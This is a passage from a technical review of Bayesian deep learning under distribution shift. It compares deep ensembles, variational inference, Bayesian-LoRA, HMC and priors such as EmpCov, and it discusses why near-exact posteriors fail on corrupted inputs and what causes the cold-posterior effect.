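Artificial distortions may not resemble the shifts that occur in use, so Seligmann and colleagues also used six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with naturally occurring shifts. For five of them, they fine-tuned a network already trained on other data, meaning that they continued its training on the new task. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE. The variational method in the last column treats only the last layer as uncertain.

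| Task and shift | Point-estimate network | Deep ensemble | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new camera sites | 70.8, 0.140 | 75.2, 0.019 | 71.8, 0.097 |
| Land use in satellite images, different years | 31.0, 0.526 | 34.2, 0.271 | 30.6, 0.448 |
| Genetic treatments of cells, new laboratory batches | 8.3, 0.262 | 12.2, 0.071 | 3.8, 0.045 |
| Toxic comments | 42.0, 0.353 | 41.9, 0.349 | 53.7, 0.362 |
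| Star ratings of products, new reviewers | 45.3, 0.067 | 45.3, 0.058 | 52.7, 0.154 |

The figures for satellite images and toxic comments are for the group on which each method did worst, where groups are regions of the world for the images and the demographic group mentioned for the comments. For product reviews, the accuracy is for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, and the ECE covers all new reviewers.

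On the image tasks, ensembles were more accurate and much better calibrated. Results were less clear on the sixth task, estimating wealth in parts of Africa from satellite images. The correlation between predictions and true values was 0.52 for the ensemble and 0.49 for the ordinary network, a difference well within the margin of error. Both were badly overconfident, though the ensemble was less so.

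The cell task has 1,139 classes, which explains the low accuracy of every method. Variational inference had the lowest ECE of the three methods, but its accuracy was less than half that of the ordinary network.

iVON did even worse on that task, with an accuracy of 0.3%, and its correlation on the wealth task was only 0.25. Seligmann and colleagues found it hard to tune, because training often failed when they used a wide prior. On the animal photographs, however, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (72.5%) and better calibrated (0.088). These results concern the version of iVON available in 2023 and do not settle how well later versions work.

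Seligmann and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that applying Bayesian methods to the last layers of a pretrained network significantly improves accuracy and calibration under shift. On the satellite images, for instance, last-layer variational inference lowered the ECE but did not raise accuracy, and a last-layer Laplace approximation reduced accuracy from 31.0% to 21.2% and raised the ECE to 0.590.

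### Ensembles of pretrained language models

On the two text tasks, ensembles did not improve accuracy and barely improved calibration. Seligmann and colleagues suspect this is because every member started from the same pretrained weights, so they all converged to the same basin of the loss and made nearly the same predictions.

But the members of their image ensembles also shared pretrained weights, with only the last layers starting from different random values, and those ensembles still helped. Training length does not explain the difference either, since the animal task took 97,000 weight updates and the toxic comments task took 84,000. The remaining explanations are the task or the network's design. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model, so the failure may be specific to it.

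Variational inference, by contrast, was much more accurate than the ordinary network on both text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues reduced the ordinary network's weight decay to test whether too much of it explained the difference, but the variational method was still more accurate. They also tested whether restricting the uncertainty to the last layer helped, but last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG did no better than the ordinary network on the reviews. The cause of the gain remains unclear.

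The gain also had little to do with shift, since it was slightly larger on familiar data. Variational inference raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.0% on reviews by familiar reviewers, and from 65.5% to 69.5% on reviews by new ones. A gain on familiar data cannot come from handling unfamiliar inputs better, so regularisation is a more likely explanation here than epistemic uncertainty. Variational inference was also more overconfident than the ordinary network on both groups.

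### Would a larger network do as well?

Ensembles are usually more accurate than single networks on familiar data too, so Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether an ensemble does better under shift than a single network that performs equally well on familiar data.

They borrowed a test from Taori and colleagues, who had noticed that a network's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on a given shifted dataset. If one plots shifted accuracy against familiar accuracy for many networks, the points lie close to a line. A network is "effectively robust" if it lies above that line, meaning that it does better on the shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict.

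Abe and colleagues plotted 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, along with ensembles of four networks of the same design. The ensembles covered ten designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The shifted data included newly collected photographs of the same classes and artificially corrupted ones. The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. When the researchers fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%.

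The same was true of the log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. It also held for ensembles that mixed different designs, and for Monte Carlo dropout. Ensembles did improve performance under shift, but they did no better than one would expect of a single network with the same score on familiar data.

A single wider network had nearly the same Brier score as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, both on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a newly collected test set (0.210). Both models improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set, about as high as between two ensembles or two large networks.

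Seligmann and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although their study did not include larger single networks. On the cell images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 10.5% on familiar batches to 8.3% on new ones, and the ensemble's fell from 15.6% to 12.2%. Each kept just under 80% of its original accuracy. On the wealth task, the correlation fell by 0.19 for the ordinary network and 0.18 for the ensemble.

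### What disagreement between members adds

Abe and colleagues also examined whether disagreement between members explains ensembles' higher uncertainty on shifted data. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, summed over the classes. Averaging the members' predictions lowers the Brier score below the members' average score by exactly this variance.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which average 0.82. Averaging their predictions gives each label a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The variance between the networks' probabilities is 0.16 for each label, or 0.32 in total, which equals the improvement from 0.82 to 0.50.

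Disagreement among ensemble members was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, as advocates of ensembles expect, but so was the members' average uncertainty. When Abe and colleagues compared only images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on familiar and shifted images. Disagreement therefore added little evidence of a shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

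An ensemble's disagreement is its estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so this is evidence against the idea that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty explains the ensembles' gains. However, Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference, in a case where they could compute it, did give more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs even after this adjustment. The problem may be that ensembles approximate the posterior poorly, not that the Bayesian argument is wrong.

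### Replies in defence of ensembles

Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks did no better than narrower ones under strong corruption. This does not necessarily contradict Abe and colleagues' conclusion, because they argue that a larger network does better under shift only if it also does better on familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues did not choose their wider networks to match the ensembles on familiar data.

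A more practical reply is that someone has to find a single network that matches the ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one is not always straightforward, whereas an ensemble reliably improves on whatever network one already has. The better choice then depends on the available computing power. Both groups agree that an ensemble beats a single one of its members under shift.

The result is also weaker for calibration than for accuracy. Abe and colleagues found little relation between a single network's ECE on familiar data and its ECE on shifted data, so they could not use ECE for this test. They instead used a related measure based on squared errors to compare ensembles with single networks that were equally well calibrated on familiar data. An ensemble may still be better calibrated than a single network of equal accuracy both before and after the shift, but that advantage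 would not be specific to shifted data.

### Fine-tuned large language models

An ensemble of large language models is expensive, so recent work puts a distribution over only a small part of the model. Most of it builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them:

$$W = W_{\text{pre}} + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

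Here $r$ is the number of columns of $B$ and of rows of $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_{\text{pre}}$ has about 16.8 million entries. With $r = 9$, $A$ and $B$ together have fewer than 74,000.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes $A$ and $B$ random. To generate each one, the method draws a 9 × 9 matrix of random numbers, expands it to full size with learned matrices, and adds Gaussian noise. Training adjusts the distribution of the small matrices by variational inference, and a learned transformation called a normalising flow lets this distribution be non-Gaussian. For each prediction, the method averages the results from four draws of $A$ and $B$. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA, and prediction about 2.8 times as long.

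Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. They then tested it on two other sets of science questions (ARC) and on exam questions in four subjects. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE.

| Test set | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 77.7, 0.098 | 77.7, 0.072 | 78.1, 0.035 | 81.6, 0.057 |
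| ARC-Challenge | 67.9, 0.222 | 68.0, 0.094 | 69.2, 0.055 | 69.5, 0.081 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7, 0.158 | 76.7, 0.063 | 78.5, 0.031 | 78.9, 0.052 |
| Computer science | 42.0, 0.342 | 43.5, 0.164 | 45.1, 0.145 | 46.3, 0.111 |
| Engineering | 41.2, 0.384 | 44.4, 0.161 | 39.1, 0.128 | 37.5, 0.204 |
| Law | 37.4, 0.352 | 37.4, 0.227 | 37.3, 0.239 | 37.9, 0.165 |
| Health | 48.3, 0.342 | 47.7, 0.174 | 49.1, 0.176 | 50.6, 0.129 |

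Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA had the best accuracy on five of the six shifted test sets, but the margins were small. It tied with dropout in law, and its largest lead over the next-best method was 1.5 points, in health. On the sixth set, engineering, it was almost 4 points less accurate than ordinary LoRA. Its accuracy advantage over ordinary LoRA shrank from 3.9 points on the familiar questions to an average of about 1 point across the six shifted sets.

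The results in the table also appear noisy. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer gets the highest probability, so it should leave accuracy unchanged. But in engineering, accuracy with temperature scaling is 3.2 points higher than with ordinary LoRA. This difference must come from something else, such as different training runs, and it is larger than most of Bayesian-LoRA's gains.

The calibration gains are much larger. On the four exam subjects, the average ECE was 0.355 for ordinary LoRA and 0.152 for Bayesian-LoRA, which was the best calibrated method on every subject except engineering. But temperature scaling alone, which doesn't need a posterior, reduced the average to 0.182, about 85% of Bayesian-LoRA's improvement. The Laplace approximation reached 0.172 and was the best calibrated on the two ARC sets, where the shift was smaller.

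### Where Bayesian-LoRA's gains come from

Lin and colleagues trained a version of their method with almost no randomness in the weights and no normalising flow. On OpenBookQA it matched ordinary LoRA, with an accuracy of 77.8% and an ECE of 0.098. The full method's gains therefore depend on its distribution over the weights, not on other details of its design. Restoring only the randomness raised accuracy to 79.0% and lowered ECE to 0.058, so the randomness accounted for nearly all of the improvement in calibration and the flow for most of the improvement in accuracy.

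This does not show whether the randomness helps by regularising the training or by providing several predictions to average. In a test of predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, ordinary LoRA had a log loss of 1.75. Bayesian-LoRA had a log loss of 1.71 with a single weight sample, which involves no averaging, and 1.66 with two. Both the training and the averaging seem to have helped, by similar amounts. Model size is not a plausible cause, since Bayesian-LoRA adds only 0.42 million trainable parameters to ordinary LoRA's 4.48 million.

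On larger models, the accuracy gains mostly disappeared. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights answered 61.9% of a set of mathematics problems correctly after Bayesian-LoRA and 61.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its ECE was lower with Bayesian-LoRA (0.063 compared with 0.090). A 14-billion-weight model solved 80% of 30 competition problems with either method, and its ECE was again lower with Bayesian-LoRA (0.053 compared with 0.113). These tests did not involve a deliberate shift like the one from science questions to law, so they show that Bayesian-LoRA improved calibration in newer models, but not that it made them more robust to shift.

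Other Bayesian versions of LoRA had mixed results. On the shifted questions, plain mean-field variational inference was better calibrated than ordinary LoRA on all six sets but less accurate on all of them. On DistilBERT, it instead raised accuracy and did not improve calibration. BLoB, which also trains a mean-field Gaussian over LoRA's weights, matched Bayesian-LoRA's accuracy on the familiar questions (81.5%) but was less accurate than ordinary LoRA on three of the six shifted sets. On familiar data, another recent method, C-LoRA, had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on four of six tasks but was less accurate on all six.

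### Using the split to adjust predictions

In all these comparisons, the methods average their predictions without using the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* does use it. For an ensemble of $M$ networks, let $f_m(x)$ be the logits of network $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ their average. The adjusted prediction is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x) + c_2\, f_m(x)}{c_1}\right)$$

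The constant $c_1$ acts like a temperature for every member. The constant $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the differences between members without moving their average logits. One chooses both constants to minimise the log loss on held-out data.

Suppose two networks read X-rays and each output a single logit for pneumonia. On a familiar image the logits are 2.0 and 2.2, and on an unfamiliar one they are 1.0 and 3.2. The averaged probabilities are 0.89 for the familiar image and 0.85 for the unfamiliar one. Setting $c_2 = 3$ triples each logit's distance from the average of 2.1. The logits become 1.8 and 2.4 for the familiar image and −1.2 and 5.4 for the unfamiliar one, and the averaged probabilities become 0.89 and 0.61. An ordinary temperature applied to the averaged predictions could lower the second probability to 0.61 only by also lowering the first to 0.64.

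On a range of text classification tasks, this method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. In some cases, an adjusted ensemble of five networks beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. Both adjustments apply to already trained networks, so the gains come from treating disagreement separately rather than from better training or a larger model.

Under shift, however, the method has the same weakness as temperature scaling. Its constants come from held-out data that resemble the training data, so they may be wrong for data from elsewhere. If all the networks give the same logits for an unfamiliar image, no value of $c_2$ will make the ensemble less confident about it.

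## Why did near-exact Bayesian inference do worse than a single trained network?

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used HMC on modern networks to approximate the posterior more closely than the methods compared so far, and tested whether the resulting BNN was more robust. It was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on photographs like those it was trained on, but it lost more accuracy on corrupted photographs than any other method they tried.

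### Sixty million passes through the data

They trained a ResNet-20, a fairly small image network, on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10. Each HMC sample required 70,248 passes through the photographs, which took about an hour on 512 TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning). They did three separate runs of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 samples of each run as warm-up. In total, HMC required about 61 million passes, compared with 500 for the point-estimate network.

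Even this inference was not exact, since some weights still had different distributions in different runs. The predictions agreed much better. For 91% of the predicted probabilities, a standard check found little difference between runs.

The table shows average accuracy on clean test photographs and on photographs corrupted in the same ways as in Ovadia and colleagues' tests. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a sampling method that needs less computation than HMC. It takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data, adds random noise to each step, and omits HMC's accept-or-reject correction.

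| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Point-estimate network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |

HMC was six points more accurate than the point-estimate network on clean photographs, but the two were about equally accurate on corrupted ones. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles do about as well under shift as their accuracy on familiar data predicts. HMC did much worse on the corrupted photographs than its accuracy on clean ones would predict.

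At the mildest level of corruption in Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, HMC was less accurate than the point-estimate network (72.4% versus 80.5%) but better calibrated (an ECE of 0.020 versus 0.128). A deep ensemble was almost as well calibrated as HMC (0.027) and much more accurate (83.8%).

Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether HMC's confidence could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images in two unfamiliar datasets, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of other classes) and SVHN (house numbers). ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors that need only one trained network. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

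| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the ensemble but did far worse than both specialised detectors when those images were house numbers. The test used the confidence of the averaged prediction, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so it does not show how well epistemic uncertainty alone would have worked.

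### Weights that never affected the training data

A second paper from 2021, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explains much of the failure. It starts with the worst case from the HMC study, in which the test photographs were strongly pixelated but people could still recognise them. HMC's accuracy on these images was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP solution.

Izmailov and colleagues illustrate the cause with MNIST's handwritten digits. Some pixels near the border are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. A weight attached to such a "dead" pixel multiplies zero, whatever its own value is, so it has no effect on the likelihood. Write $w_d$ for this weight and $w_r$ for all the rest. If the prior treats $w_d$ as independent of the rest, the posterior is

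$$p(w_d, w_r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w_r)\,p(w_r)\,p(w_d)$$

The last factor is the prior for $w_d$, which the data don't change. Each posterior draw therefore gives $w_d$ a random value from the prior. The MAP solution instead sets $w_d$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

The two methods make similar predictions as long as pixels that were always black in training stay black. Suppose the training X-rays come from Hospital A and always have black corners, but Hospital B prints a bright label in one corner. The label doesn't affect the MAP solution's predictions, because the weights attached to those pixels are zero. In the BNN, each draw from the posterior has random weights on those pixels, which multiply the label's brightness and pass the result to the next layer.

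### How random weights change the average

One might expect the random weights to cancel out in the average. In a linear model they do. Suppose a model has two inputs. The first is 1 and its weight is known to be 1. The second was always 0 in training, so its weight $w$ still has its prior distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If the second input is now 3, the model's output is

$$z = 1 \times 1 + 3w$$

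The average of $z$ is still 1, because $w$ averages zero, but its variance rises by $3^2 \times 1 = 9$. The model makes the same average prediction with much less certainty, which is how BNNs are supposed to behave. Izmailov and colleagues prove more generally that the average prediction in Bayesian linear regression equals the MAP prediction.

Now pass $z$ through a ReLU unit. About 37% of the draws give a negative $z$. These draws used to cancel out the large positive ones, but now they count as zero, so the average rises. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

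$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability and $\phi$ the density of a standard Gaussian. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, this gives $0.63 + 1.13 = 1.76$. The MAP solution, with $w = 0$, still outputs 1. If the second input were 10, the BNN's average would be about 4.5.

A narrower prior helps less than expected, because the effects of many weights can add up. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 0.01 for their MNIST networks. With that prior, if 100 dead pixels receive noise with a standard deviation of 3, the expected extra variance is $100 \times 0.01 \times 9 = 9$, the same as in the example.

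The first HMC study had already found signs of this in a small MNIST network. On digits with added noise of standard deviation 3, an ordinarily trained network classified nearly 60% correctly, while a single HMC sample classified only about 20% correctly. Averaging many HMC samples made up for the weakness of each one on clean digits, but on noisy digits the average was still less accurate than the ordinarily trained network.

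Justified uncertainty about the weights can therefore make the prediction itself worse. The posterior correctly reflects that the training data contain no information about the dead pixels, and the BNN does become less certain when they light up. But the same weight draws produce both this uncertainty and the digit prediction, so the BNN cannot keep the uncertainty from affecting its reading of a digit it could otherwise recognise. Izmailov and colleagues reject the view that a BNN need only flag such images for someone else to diagnose. They argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not express near-total ignorance about an image that is still clearly recognisable.

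The main cause is the prior. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a central one. People who choose this prior usually don't believe that, but if it were true, averaging over the corner pixel's possible effects would be the right policy.

### Any pattern that never changes in training

Dead pixels are easy to find and remove, but the problem is more general. Suppose all the training inputs satisfy some linear equation

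$$c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots + c_m x_m = c_0$$

The dead pixel is one case of a linear equation that holds for every training image, $x_1 = 0$. Another is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, where two pixels always have the same brightness. The data can then determine only the sum of their two weights, because the difference doesn't affect the predictions on those images. Izmailov and colleagues prove that with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance in the first layer, the combination of weights that corresponds to any such equation keeps its prior distribution, while the MAP solution sets it to zero. When a test image violates the equation, the random weights drawn from the prior affect the Bayesian network's predictions.

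They checked this with principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Along the directions with almost no variation, the first-layer weights in the HMC samples were spread almost exactly as in the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They then added noise to test digits along only 50 directions at a time. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation badly hurt the BNN's performance but hardly affected the MAP solution. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

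A convolutional network is different because it slides the same small filter over the whole image, so no weight belongs to one pixel. The effect therefore depends on whether the small patches that the filter covers satisfy a linear equation. This helps predict which corruptions do harm. Moving a digit sideways leaves the patches much the same, and BNNs handled that well. Random noise creates patches unlike any in training, and it was among the most harmful corruptions.

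Small datasets should cause the same problem even without a deliberate shift, since fewer images leave more directions without variation. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP solution reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, their accuracies differed by no more than 0.1 points.

The BNNs also did worse on a shift that involved no artificial noise. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the BNNs were nearly 20 points less accurate than the MAP solution. But when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on STL-10, a similar collection of photographs, the BNNs beat the MAP solution and lost only to deep ensembles.

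### Why cruder approximations escape

Each member of a deep ensemble is roughly a MAP solution, so its unused weights are near zero and the ensemble's average is protected in the same way. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from late in training, after weight decay has pulled the unused combinations towards zero. Monte Carlo dropout switches off parts of a network that is close to a MAP solution.

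Mean-field variational inference avoids this problem for a different reason. For the two pixels that always have the same brightness, the exact posterior can have a small variance for the sum of their weights and a large variance for the difference. A mean-field Gaussian treats the weights as independent, so the sum and the difference must have the same variance. Fitting the data requires a very small variance for the sum, so the variance of the difference becomes very small too. This keeps the prediction stable when a shift makes the two pixels differ. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, the same limitation was harmful because it prevented mean-field networks from representing uncertainty between clusters of data.

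The protection is incomplete, because a mean-field Gaussian can represent the prior for a single dead pixel perfectly well. Izmailov and colleagues compared three methods on MNIST with a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights:

| Test digits | MAP solution | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
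| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The explanation correctly predicts that the mean-field network would rank between the other two under random noise, but not that it would do better than both with changed brightness or added stripes. The paper also doesn't explain why SGLD was the most robust method in the first study, even though SGLD is also meant to sample from the posterior.

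In the first study, Izmailov and colleagues suggested that the gains of practical Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign that these methods approximate the posterior poorly. Their results only partly support this. Among the sampling methods, the one whose predictions on corrupted images were closest to HMC's was 76.4% accurate, compared with 78.8% for SGLD. But the point-estimate network's predictions were furthest from HMC's, and it was also less accurate than every other approximation.

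Ordinary training can also leave a network vulnerable to shift if it doesn't use weight decay. Unused weights then stay at their starting values, and Izmailov and colleagues found that larger starting values made networks less robust to most corruptions. This is a problem for the fix suggested by Young's linear model, which is to start each ensemble member from weights drawn from the prior and keep it close to them. The members would disagree by the right amount in a linear model, but in a ReLU network each would keep the kind of random weights that harmed HMC.

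### A prior that follows the data

If the prior is to blame, a different prior might help. Heavier-tailed distributions over the weights did not solve the problem, because they also leave unused weights spread out. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed EmpCov (for "empirical covariance"), a Gaussian prior for the first layer with covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the training inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing, so the prior variance is only $\varepsilon$. In the ReLU example, setting $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ reduces the extra variance from 9 to 0.0009, and the average output stays at 1. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, so it does not count any label twice.

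EmpCov improved accuracy on most corruptions of CIFAR-10 and made BNNs competitive with deep ensembles. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under random noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little on digits with fog or changed brightness.

Those two corruptions make the image lighter or darker on average. If every pixel increases by $c$, a filter's output changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights. A large negative change can push every output below zero, and the ReLU units then set them all to zero, which removes whatever the filter had detected. Izmailov and colleagues designed another prior to keep the sum of each filter's weights close to zero. It greatly improved accuracy under fog and changed brightness, but not under random noise. Each prior thus helps with the kind of shift it was designed for. With EmpCov, the BNN still did worse than the MAP solution on CIFAR-10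 photographs with altered contrast.

EmpCov also assumes that directions with a lot of variation are the useful ones. To test a case where this is false, the researchers added ten pixels that revealed the correct label to the training digits, but not to the test digits. In fully connected networks, accuracy was 90.8% with the standard prior, 88.7% for the MAP solution and 87.0% with EmpCov. The ten pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. The researchers also note that in photographs of digits on patterned wallpaper, the wallpaper might account for most of the variation.

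Making the network ignore new directions also has the drawback that D'Angelo and Henning warn of. EmpCov removes nearly all the added uncertainty along with the error, so the network stays confident even if the bright label means the image came from an unsuitable scanner.

Slavutsky and Blei draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same situation. They consider a model with two inputs, one of which hardly varies in training, and argue that predictive uncertainty should increase when that input takes a new value. They design a prior that adapts to the new inputs to produce this increase. Which response is better depends on whether the input that hardly varied affects the outcome, which can't be determined from the training data.

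### Later evidence

*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) supports the original finding with a different sampler. It trains a small network to guide the sampler, which then explores more of the posterior and gives predictions similar to HMC's on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. The sampler was competitive with other methods under mild corruption, but its accuracy fell sharply as the corruption increased. Deep ensembles beat it at every level, and HMC generally did worst. This confirms that the weakness is not peculiar to one HMC run, but the paper does not test whether unused weights caused it.

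### Cold posteriors

A separate dispute concerns familiar data. A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that the posterior gave worse predictions than a single trained network even without a shift. They obtained better results by changing the posterior to

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

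with a temperature $T$ below 1. Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, this one sharpens the distribution over weights. Setting $T = 0.1$ has the same effect on the likelihood as including every training example ten times. It also divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy improved clearly at temperatures below 0.1 and stayed high down to 0.0001. The best temperatures for classifying film reviews were about 0.01 to 0.2. They called these sharpened distributions cold posteriors and listed eight earlier papers that had used something similar, two of them by accident, and got good results. They asked why anyone should work on approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts poorly.

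This seems to contradict the HMC study, in which the BNN beat ensembles at $T = 1$. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code and traced the difference on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation (training on randomly flipped or cropped copies of the images), which the HMC study had not used. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without.

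So a BNN does not always need a cold posterior. But the network that used cooling and data augmentation was more accurate than HMC (89.6%), which gives practitioners a reason to keep using both.

### A model that assumes too much noise

In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) argue that a correct posterior needs sharpening because of the way classifiers represent aleatoric uncertainty. In regression, researchers can specify how noisy the outcomes are by setting the noise variance. The standard likelihood for classification has no such setting, so people use the same model whether a tenth of the labels are wrong or none are.

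They illustrate the effect with a dataset of 100 classes. Suppose that, before seeing the label of a training image, the model regards all sets of class probabilities as equally plausible. This is like starting with one count for each class. Seeing the label adds one count to the correct class, so its expected probability is only $2/101$, or about 2%. If the labels are reliable, that is far too low. Applying $T = 0.01$ to the likelihood makes the label count 100 times, which raises the expected probability to $101/200$, or 50.5%. A real network's prior does not treat all class probabilities as equally plausible, so its confidence may be higher or lower than in this example.

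Augmentation makes the problem worse. If each image has $K$ altered copies, the usual procedure counts each copy's label as only $1/K$ of an observation. These fractions add up to one full observation if the copies are identical, but if the network treats them as unrelated images, each has only a fraction of a label to support it. The network then fits the training data less closely, unless cooling restores the lost weight.

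To avoid cooling, Kapoor and colleagues changed the model to favor confident predictions on the training images. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the new model did nearly as well at $T = 1$ as at any other temperature, while the standard model did best at $T = 0.001$.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) traces the excess noise to how people build datasets. Suppose that $S$ people label every image and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If the model gives probability $p$ to one person choosing "cat", the probability that all of them do is $p^S$. The likelihood should therefore count each label $S$ times instead of once, and cooling it to $T = 1/S$ does this.

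Several experiments support this. Aitchison trained networks on galaxy photographs, either a random selection or those on which volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the error rate and the log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the high-agreement photographs, but by only about 20% on the random selection. Training on about 50 people's labels for each CIFAR-10 image almost eliminated the benefit of cooling. So did adding random errors to the labels, and with enough errors cooling became harmful.

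Fifty labels per image strengthen the likelihood much as cooling does, so the second result partly follows from the experiment's design. Aitchison accepts this but replies that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway. A stronger objection is that HMC did well at $T = 1$ in the HMC study, which used the same carefully labelled CIFAR-10 images, so careful labelling alone does not make a cold posterior necessary.

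Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) also argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors overstate label noise. They show that for Gaussian process regression, a posterior at any temperature is also an exact posterior under a different prior, but they found no such equivalence for classification.

### What remains disputed

In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) found a flaw in Kapoor and colleagues' fix. Its approximation for numerical stability changes the likelihood as well as the prior. Marek and colleagues' own prior, DirClip, favours confident predictions on the training images only up to a limit, which keeps the posterior valid. It nearly matched a cold posterior without changing the likelihood.

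They also showed that widening the usual Gaussian prior is no substitute. Networks drawn from a wide prior make very confident predictions, but after training at $T = 1$, the posterior had low confidence on the training images no matter how wide the prior was.

Other causes probably contribute. Marek and colleagues cite work in which cooling still helped when the likelihood was valid for augmented images. They also cite work in which the benefit grew as the dataset shrank, which suggests that the prior plays a role. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), cooling helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits. Misspecification alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit, because a misspecified model can also overfit. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that researchers have still not fully explained the effect.

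A wrong assumption about noise affects the estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier linear regression, a higher noise variance also raised the epistemic part, and that increase is an error if the outcomes are less noisy than the model assumes. Similarly, a classifier that overstates label noise learns too little from each example, so its epistemic estimate may be too high as well as its aleatoric one.

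### Does cooling restore robustness?

Cooling should help with dead pixels because it also sharpens the prior. At $T = 0.01$, the variance of the unused weight in the ReLU example falls from 1 to 0.01, and the average output returns from 1.76 to about 1.00. Marek and colleagues note that the cold posterior approaches a deep ensemble as $T$ approaches zero.

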